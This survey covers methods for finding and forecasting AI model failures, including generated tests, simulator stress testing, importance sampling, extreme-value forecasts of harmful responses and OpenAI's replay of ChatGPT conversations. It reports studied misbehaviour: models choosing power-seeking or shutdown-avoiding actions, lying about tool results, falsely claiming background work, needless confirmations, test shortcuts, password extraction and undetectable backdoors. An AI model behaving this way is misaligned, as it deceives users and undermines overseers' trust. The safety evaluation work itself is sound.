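Language models can now write new test cases cheaply. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) compared people with GPT-3.5 at this task. They started with errors that smaller text classifiers had made with high confidence. They had provoked some of these errors by changing a word, such as replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" in a film review. For each error, a person or GPT-3.5 suggested a cause, guessed at a different cause that might produce other errors, and wrote new examples of both. One participant guessed that using "evil" in place of "bad" might also cause errors, and wrote a review that called a film's special effects evil.

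Retraining on the new examples written by people reduced the classifiers' confident errors by 15.78%. The examples written by GPT-3.5 reduced them by 22.37% and cost less than a tenth as much. People did better on some tasks, especially familiar ones. Most of the confident errors remained in both cases, and Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction is only indirect evidence that the guesses were right.

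More recent systems generate tests, run them and use the results to choose the next ones. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained one model to ask questions that expose the weaknesses of another, which answers questions about images. The questioning model found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that none of the alternatives had covered. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which describes a small model that also answers questions about images, started its search from a list of suspected weaknesses. Over several rounds, the search rewrote every item and found kinds of failure that were not on the original list, such as refusals and nonsensical arithmetic.

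*FATE-VLA* (2026) uses past results to predict which test situations will make a robot-control model fail, much as an assessor does. It combines these predictions with a search for varied situations. Across four models, its tests produced failure rates up to 29.7% higher than random testing did.

A failure found with generated inputs matters only if it could happen in real use. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) generated requests for an in-car assistant and grouped the failures by cause. In one case the assistant refused a request containing the phrase "kill the fan", probably because it treated "kill" as malicious. A BMW expert with seven years of experience testing such assistants judged all the proposed types of failure realistic.

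Generated tests can themselves be faulty. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tests for agents that do tasks such as editing code and handling spreadsheets. Over 1,451 attempts to build a test, automated checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewing model rejected 638 more that had passed those checks. The most common fault was a shortcut that would have let the agent pass without doing the work. An agent can also fail such tests for reasons largely unrelated to its abilities, such as a requirement missing from the instructions.

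ProbeAgent also tests whether an explanation of a failure predicts new failures. Suppose an agent adds up a column of figures but stops without saving the report. ProbeAgent might propose that the agent fails to save its work after a calculation, and then build tasks with different data and file formats that still require a saved result. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a language model judges whether it makes the same error. The table gives the results for 119 explanations.

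| Result on the new tasks | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two thirds of them | 20 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Error never recurred | 48 |
| Too few tasks to judge (fewer than three) | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks, 21% predicted the error reliably and 51% never predicted it. Some of those explanations were probably wrong, while others may have described an error that the agent makes only occasionally. Either way, a developer who accepted a plausible explanation of each failure would usually have been wrong about when it would happen again.

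A search can find more failures without revealing a new kind of failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) searched for natural rewordings that would make a language model fail exam questions it had previously answered correctly. The search was guided by a score that was based on the model's internal activity and fixed in advance. The score helped find such rewordings, but they did not form a new family that would work on other questions.

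### Searching for failures in a simulator

Developers of cars, aircraft and robots can search for failures in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Here, *x* is a sequence of disturbances, which are things the system does not control, such as sensor errors and the movements of pedestrians. The developer supplies a probability *p*(*x*) for each sequence, and the simulator determines whether the sequence leads to a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Developers use techniques such as importance sampling for the third task.

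Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding likely failures. It treats the search as a game in which a program controls the disturbances:

1. At each moment, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a distance reading.
2. The simulator calculates how the system responds and what happens next.
3. At the end of the run, the program receives a reward if the system failed, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. If the system did not fail, the reward depends on how close it came.
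4. The program repeats this many times and learns which choices earn the most.

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction to the subject, defines the goal as minimising a function of a sequence *x*. The function measures how far the system was from failing if the sequence causes no failure, and equals −*p*(*x*), the negative of the sequence's probability, if it does. The minimum is therefore the most likely failure. Without the probability, the program might choose a pedestrian who sprints into the side of the car, which no driver could avoid.

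The single most likely failure may not represent most failures. Suppose a run has ten moments, each with a 10% chance of an unusual disturbance. Crash A happens only if the third and fourth moments are unusual and the rest are normal, which has a probability of 0.1² × 0.9⁸, or about 0.43%. Crash B needs three unusual moments, but 45 combinations of three cause it. Each combination has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.048%, for a total of about 2.2%. Adaptive stress testing would favour crash A, but five out of six crashes would be of type B.

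Sampling from the distribution of failures avoids this problem. The aim is to draw failures in proportion to how often they would occur:

*p*(*x* | *x* ∈ F) = *p*(*x*) / P(*x* ∈ F) if *x* is in F, and 0 otherwise

Here F is the failure region and P(*x* ∈ F) is the failure rate in the simulator. In the example, about five sixths of the samples would be crash B, and crash A would still appear.

Drawing such samples by running the simulator at random and keeping the failures can be extremely slow. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) includes a simulated lander that fails about 5.6 times in 10 million runs. The researchers ran it 2 billion times, which took 520 days of sampling time and, at that rate, would yield only about 1,100 failures. They proposed training a diffusion model, a type of generator often used for images, to produce disturbances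 that cause failures. They limited this method to 100,000 runs, a number that would most likely produce no failures if the runs were random.

A sampler can also keep finding the same kind of failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) therefore measures coverage as well as the share of samples that fail. It places a grid over the possible disturbances and measures how far each grid point is from the nearest sampled failure. A sampler that produced a thousand variations of one crash would have poor coverage, even though every sample failed.

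These samples are recordings of individual crashes, so someone still has to describe what they have in common. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, proposes searching for descriptions in a formal language for events over time, which could express conditions such as "the pedestrian stops within two seconds of entering the road". *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, presents failure analysis by sampling and other ways of testing autonomous systems in a common mathematical framework.

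All the results depend on the simulator, because it determines both F and *p*(*x*). If its simulated cameras never have glare, no search will find a crash caused by glare. If its pedestrians are less predictable than real ones, it may produce crashes that would not happen on a road. Even when the simulator identifies every failure correctly, wrong probabilities can change which failures seem most important. If the chance of an unusual disturbance in the earlier example were 1% instead of 10%, crash A would account for about 69% of crashes instead of 17%, although the car and its failure region would be the same.

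### What each method requires and covers

| | Slice discovery | Search with people or language models | Search in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Labelled test data with enough errors to group | Someone to propose or select cases, and a reliable way to check the answers | A realistic simulator and probabilities for the disturbances |
| Inputs absent from the test data | Usually not covered | Covered if people or models create or find new cases | Covered if the simulator can produce them |
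| Evidence that findings predict new failures | 73% of descriptions based on Domino slices were correct | 21% of ProbeAgent's adequately tested explanations recurred dependably | Requires comparison with real tests |

The two percentages in the table measure different things, so we cannot conclude from them that slice discovery predicts better. Johnson and colleagues tested descriptions on images from the same collection, while Huang and colleagues deliberately changed the task. A description that holds for other photographs in a collection might not hold for photographs taken in a new city or with a new camera.

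The methods can compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Engineers who find a slice of snowy streets where the model fails could simulate more snow, and they could use a crash in the simulator to decide which real photographs to collect. They would then need to test the model on those photographs, because neither a coherent slice nor a simulated crash establishes how it behaves on real streets.

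A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model fails seriously on a slice like those in the Domino tests. Suppose also that Domino would find such a slice 36% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If Domino finds nothing, the chance that the slice exists falls only to 39%. Better algorithms and more computing power would help in many cases, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have failures that no efficient test can find.

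## Forecasting the rate of failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer whose tests and searches have found no failures still needs to know how often the model will fail in use. A language model may answer a few thousand test questions before release and billions afterwards, so a failure that never occurred in testing can occur every day. Clean test results give limited information about such failures, so researchers have tried to learn more by deliberately testing dangerous inputs and by extrapolating from near misses.

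### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a share *r* of inputs, and that a tester tries *n* inputs drawn independently from actual use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *r* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* when *r* is small. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so the model could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure.

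The tests must also be independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats repeated answers to one prompt as independent trials, but warns that correlated answers would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. In the extreme case where a model either always or never fails on a given prompt, running 100 prompts 30 times each would give no more information than running each once, so the bound after 3,000 tests would be 3% instead of 0.1%.

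In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot practically show that safety-critical software is reliable enough. A common target for critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. Engineers can combine several separately written programs so that the system fails only when enough of them fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that this does not avoid the problem, because engineers would then have to show that the programs fail independently, which tests also cannot establish at such low rates.

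### Importance sampling

A tester can learn more from each test by using importance sampling, which means choosing dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and then correcting for the oversampling.

Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* in actual use and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the test. The tester draws *n* inputs from *q* and gives each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*x_i*)/*q*(*x_i*), summed over the inputs *x_i* that lie in F

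An input that is 500 times as common in the test as in use gets a weight of 1/500, so on average the weighting cancels the oversampling.

For example, suppose one drive in 1,000 involves blinding glare, and a car's model fails on 1% of those drives and on no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random drives would probably include no failures. If the tester instead arranges for half of the 10,000 drives to have glare, about 50 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Random testing would need about 5 million drives to produce as many failures.

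The tester had to know that glare was dangerous. Suppose that the model also fails on half of all drives through thick dust, which make up one drive in 20,000. The true failure rate is then 3.5 in 100,000, but the glare-heavy test would include a dust failure only about 12% of the time. Otherwise, the estimate would still be about 1 in 100,000, which leaves out more than two thirds of the risk. When a dust failure did occur, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 21 in 100,000, six times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but a developer who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low.

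### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used importance sampling to test two simulated agents at DeepMind, a car that had to avoid hitting walls and a humanoid that had to stay standing. The typical humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 random episodes, more than the researchers had used to train it, would still have had a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

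The researchers needed to know which starting conditions were dangerous, but the finished agents failed too rarely to teach them. They therefore used failures from earlier in training:

1. During training, record each starting condition and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network *f*(*x*) to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition *x* and the stage of training.
3. Draw starting conditions at random, but keep each one only with probability √*f*(*x*).
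4. Run the finished agent on those that remain and weight each failure in proportion to 1/√*f*(*x*).

The square root of *f* gives the most precise estimate when the outcome is partly random and *f* is accurate. If one starting point has a 4% chance of failure and another has a 1% chance, the tester runs the first twice as often, relative to how common each one is.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided testing |
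|---|---|---|
| To find one failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the car's failure rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. Guided testing saved much less when estimating a rate than when finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

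The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when they are unrelated. Training tends to remove the failures an agent encounters, so the remaining ones may be of a different kind. When the researchers restarted one humanoid agent from the conditions that had caused falls in training, it did not fall, although it could still fall from other starting conditions.

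### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating much smaller probabilities. They gave small language models eight kinds of random text, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They selected tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

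Two of the methods use importance sampling, relying on the model's gradients to find changes to the text that would make the target token more likely. Quadratic logit decomposition instead splits the model's final internal activity on each text into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 texts, this would give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

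Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that do not search for failures, because finding an example of a failure can be much harder than estimating its probability. For instance, it is infeasible to find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random.

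The methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the researchers' measure of error infinite. To compare the methods, the researchers therefore adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no text that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

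Parulekar and Liu also adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw many samples of the model's internal activity and score each by how close it comes to producing the target token.
2. Keep the samples above a threshold and record what share of them passed.
3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the threshold.
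4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the surviving samples produce the target token.

The estimate is the product of the recorded shares. If 10% of samples pass at each of seven stages, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million. The samples come from a simplified statistical model of the network's activity, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to a poor match between this model and the actual activity.

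Which method was best depended on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton's measure is

error = (true/estimate) − ln(true/estimate) − 1

The error measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition beat multilevel splitting on this measure because the penalty for overestimates is small. Under a measure that penalizes both kinds of error about equally, multilevel splitting did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition because it overestimates.

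The failures in these experiments are still far from the ones developers worry about. The texts were random strings of tokens. A developer who feared one particular token could block it, but harmful behaviour usually spans many tokens and can take many forms.

### Extrapolating from the highest-risk queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast harmful behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller set of test queries. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. The elicitation probability of a query *x*, written *p*(*x*), is the probability that the query produces the behaviour. Two queries that the model refused in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, so a count of failures overlooks queries that came close to producing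 one.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate *p*(*x*) for each of *m* test queries.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5 and 50% becomes 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the *i*-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as *S* = *i*/*m*. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
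4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the result back into a probability:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

*p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate, for example, the height of a once-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises.

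Suppose the highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is −1.8, the tenth highest is −2.4, and the fitted line passes through both points. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.6 to the expected highest score.

| Queries | Forecast highest score | Forecast highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.8 | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.6 | 16% |
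| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 37% |

In the test, the model would refuse even the most dangerous query more than 99% of the time. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that gets past the model's refusals about once in six tries. The forecast depends heavily on the slope of the line, which is estimated from only ten points. If each tenfold increase in queries added 0.4 instead of 0.6, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6.6%.

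### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries in deployment. The forecast for it is *p*(*n*), as in the table.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. To forecast it, the developer finds the number of queries at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, the line reaches 50% at about 4 million queries, so about one query in 4 million should have an elicitation probability above 50%.

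Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers each of the *n* queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(*x_1*)) × (1 − *p*(*x_2*)) × … × (1 − *p*(*x_n*))

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is tiny. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. A company that wants to block especially effective prompts would look at worst-query risk, but one that cannot tolerate a single harmful response needs to know the aggregate risk.

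### Accuracy of the forecasts

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling any responses. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to make forecasts and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 others. They also tested whether different instructions from a developer, such as to act as a health assistant, would lead a model answering multiple-choice questions to choose misaligned actions, including seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

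The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 10. The simpler method in the last column fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
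| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous substances were within a factor of 10 of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

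The errors for misaligned actions were small partly because some test sets already contained instructions that made the model choose the misaligned answer, which made the task easier. When no instruction in the test set gave that answer a probability above 50%, so that the developer would have had no warning, the error in worst-query risk rose from 0.06 to 0.19.

The researchers also ran a smaller test that counted any response containing a key piece of dangerous information, not just one exact answer. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst-query risk would exceed 50%.

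Jones and colleagues describe several limits. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test set to another, and a small test set may not include scores from the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, whereas a real one could be millions of times larger. They drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but in real use the queries change as attackers learn what works and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Testing on past conversations would make the queries more realistic, but would not show what users will ask next.

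### Estimating the probability of any harmful response

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They make a version of the model that gives harmful responses more often, sample from it, and weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the modified model's. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

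Their experiments also show that checking one response per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When the small open model Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimated risk. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. A test set with only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk, even if the estimate for every query in it were perfect.

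Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. They extrapolated much less far than Jones and colleagues did, since the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. Some of the individual estimates are also hard to check. The lowest are below 1 in 100 billion, but Angell and colleagues compared their method with samples of 10,000 responses. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless responses show only that the probability of a harmful one is below about 3 in 10,000.

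### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (the current version is titled *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*), worked out what determines the error of the straight-line forecast. They consider the gap between the forecast and the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, and divide it into four parts:

forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

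The rank term comes from using a few top scores from a small sample to predict the top score of a larger one. Apart from a scaling factor, it depends only on how many scores the developer uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. Its average is positive for nearly any choice a developer would make, including using ten scores to forecast a deployment 100 times the size of the test. In typical cases, then, the forecast is somewhat too high, which is usually safer than too low.

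The curvature term appears when the true relationship is not a straight line. The forecast is too high if very high scores are rarer than the line implies, and too low if they are more common.

The occupancy term appears when deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary inputs, so a line fitted to them contains no information about the dangerous kind. The forecast failure rate can be far too low even if the line fits the test scores perfectly.

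This situation is easy to produce. In one of their experiments, about 0.15% of tasks were of a dangerous kind, so a test set contained 0.15 of them on average and a deployment set about three. About 86% of such test sets would contain none, and about 95% of deployment sets at least one. As in the importance sampling example with thick dust, the developer gets a low estimate because the test never included the conditions that cause most of the harm.

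Schwarzer and Niekum also examined real chatbot conversations, using several scores, such as response length and a toxicity rating. The shape of the distribution at its high end varied greatly with the score and the sample size, so no single correction would fix all forecasts.

### The forecastability loss

Since the distribution of scores depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They train it to reduce what they call the forecastability loss:

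loss = Σ_j *w_j* × (forecast of the *j*-th highest score − actual *j*-th highest score)²

The sum covers the highest scores in a simulated deployment, and the weights *w_j* give equal importance to each tenfold increase in deployment size. Training works as follows:

1. Split a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set.
2. Score the model on both, fit a line to the ten highest test scores, and forecast the highest deployment scores.
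3. Calculate the loss and adjust the model's weights to reduce it, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would raise the risk on a task.
4. Add a penalty that discourages the model from losing its existing abilities.
5. Repeat with a new random split. With a fixed split, the model learned to change its scores on particular test inputs without improving the overall shape.

The researchers first tried this on a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model's instructions contain a secret password that it must not reveal, and a prompt's risk score depends on the probability that the model reveals the password in response. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but a few were much more effective computer-generated attacks. They tested the trained model on passwords that were not in its training data.

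In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but a rare few were full of them. The risk score was the agent's regret, meaning how far its expected result fell short of the best possible one.

The table compares forecastability training with training the model directly to reduce its risk on the same tasks. The forecast rows give the reduction in squared error for the most dangerous input, so a 60-fold reduction means the error itself shrank about 8-fold. "Correction" means a simple adjustment made to the forecast after training.

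| | Direct training | Forecastability training |
|---|---|---|
| Password game: forecast error | less than 20-fold reduction | about 60-fold reduction |
| Password game: forecast error with correction | less than 20-fold reduction | about 75-fold reduction |
| Grid: forecast error | 15-fold reduction | 14-fold reduction |
| Grid: forecast error with correction | 26-fold reduction | 52-fold reduction |
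| Grid: worst regret, compared with before | 1/2.6 | 1/3.5 |

In the password game, direct training and forecastability training both made the most dangerous prompt almost certain to fail, but forecastability training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much. On the grid, forecastability training was no better than direct training at reducing forecast error until the researchers added the correction.

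A trial with a larger language model gave the same ranking of methods but smaller gains, mainly because the original forecasts were already more accurate. The researchers chose tasks whose risk they could calculate exactly and adjust by gradient descent. For a long conversation or a robot in a real building, a developer would have to estimate the risk from samples, which would make the training much harder.

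### Whether a predictable model is safer

Schwarzer and Niekum found that training on the forecastability loss alone often made models more predictable by making them worse. For example, a model that reveals every password is perfectly predictable. They illustrated this with a simpler version of the password game, removing the rule against raising the risk. Before training, the forecast for the most dangerous prompt corresponded to a 35% chance of revealing the password, while the actual chance was 93%. After training, both were about 98%.

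The safety gains in the main experiments therefore depended on the rule against raising risk. Under this rule, when the forecast for an input is too low, the model can reduce the error only by becoming safer on that input. A developer could also train a model directly for safety, as with the comparison models, and in the password game this reduced the risk just as much.

Predictability is still useful when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a hospital can tolerate one serious error in 2,000 uses. One model has a forecast rate of 1 in 10,000, accurate to within a factor of 2, so its true rate is at most 1 in 5,000. Another has a forecast rate of 1 in 100,000, accurate only to within a factor of 100, so its true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The second model probably fails less often, but the hospital has good reason to choose the first, because the second could exceed its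 limit.

That choice is sound only if the stated accuracy holds in use, which forecastability training only partly assures. The pool of training tasks included the dangerous kind of input, even though most small test sets drawn from it did not. The password experiment shows that the improvement carries over to new passwords, but the prompts came from the same kinds of attack. If an attacker invented a different kind, the model's scores on it might not follow the line. Researchers could test this by leaving one kind of attack out of the training pool and checking whether the forecast still holds when that attack appears in deployment.

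## Replaying real conversations with a new model before release

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of harmful behaviour against a larger set of computer-written queries, which may differ from what people ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI checked theirs against real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they replayed past conversations through an unreleased model and counted how often its replies broke the rules. After release, they made the same count on the model's real conversations.

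OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts help find weaknesses, but a model that fails on 10% of them may fail on only one ordinary message in 10,000. They also cover only the failures that someone thought to test.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
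2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and have another model grade the replies. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

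The replays for GPT-5.4 predicted that it would falsely claim to be working in the background in 12.1 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 8.3, so the prediction was about 1.5 times the actual rate.

The forecast depends on people using the new model much as they used the old one. It also covers only one reply per conversation, so the simulated user never reacts to what the new model writes. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

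### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. The results may not hold for the excluded kinds of use.

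The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned.

The researchers compared the replays with two simpler forecasts. The first was that each misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The second was based on results on the difficult prompts, which existed for nine categories. They converted these results into rates by fitting a line to the test results and real rates of the three earlier models.

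The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, presented a pilot version mainly as a check for large increases. After the release, the team made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so these main forecasts were blind to the outcomes, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

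### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

The replays predicted the direction of large changes well. The table covers the nine categories that also had difficult prompts, across three changes of model.

| Change in the real rate | Replays correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

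When Williams and colleagues included all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted 84% of the large changes. For small changes, neither method did much better than a coin toss.

The 92% is based on only 13 changes, four of which came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were in one category, extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. On the other ten large changes, the replays were right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a much smaller advantage than on all 13.

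### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of category and model. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

A forecast can easily achieve a high correlation with the actual rates, because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. To be useful, the replays have to predict the new model's rates better than simply assuming they will match the previous model's.

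They did not do so in the registered test. The team scored a forecast rate *p* against the *K* cases that graders found in *N* real replies:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Averaged over the 20 categories, the replays scored slightly worse than the old rates (p = 0.66 in a test of whether they did better). The replays had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which categories' rates will change that much.

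The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
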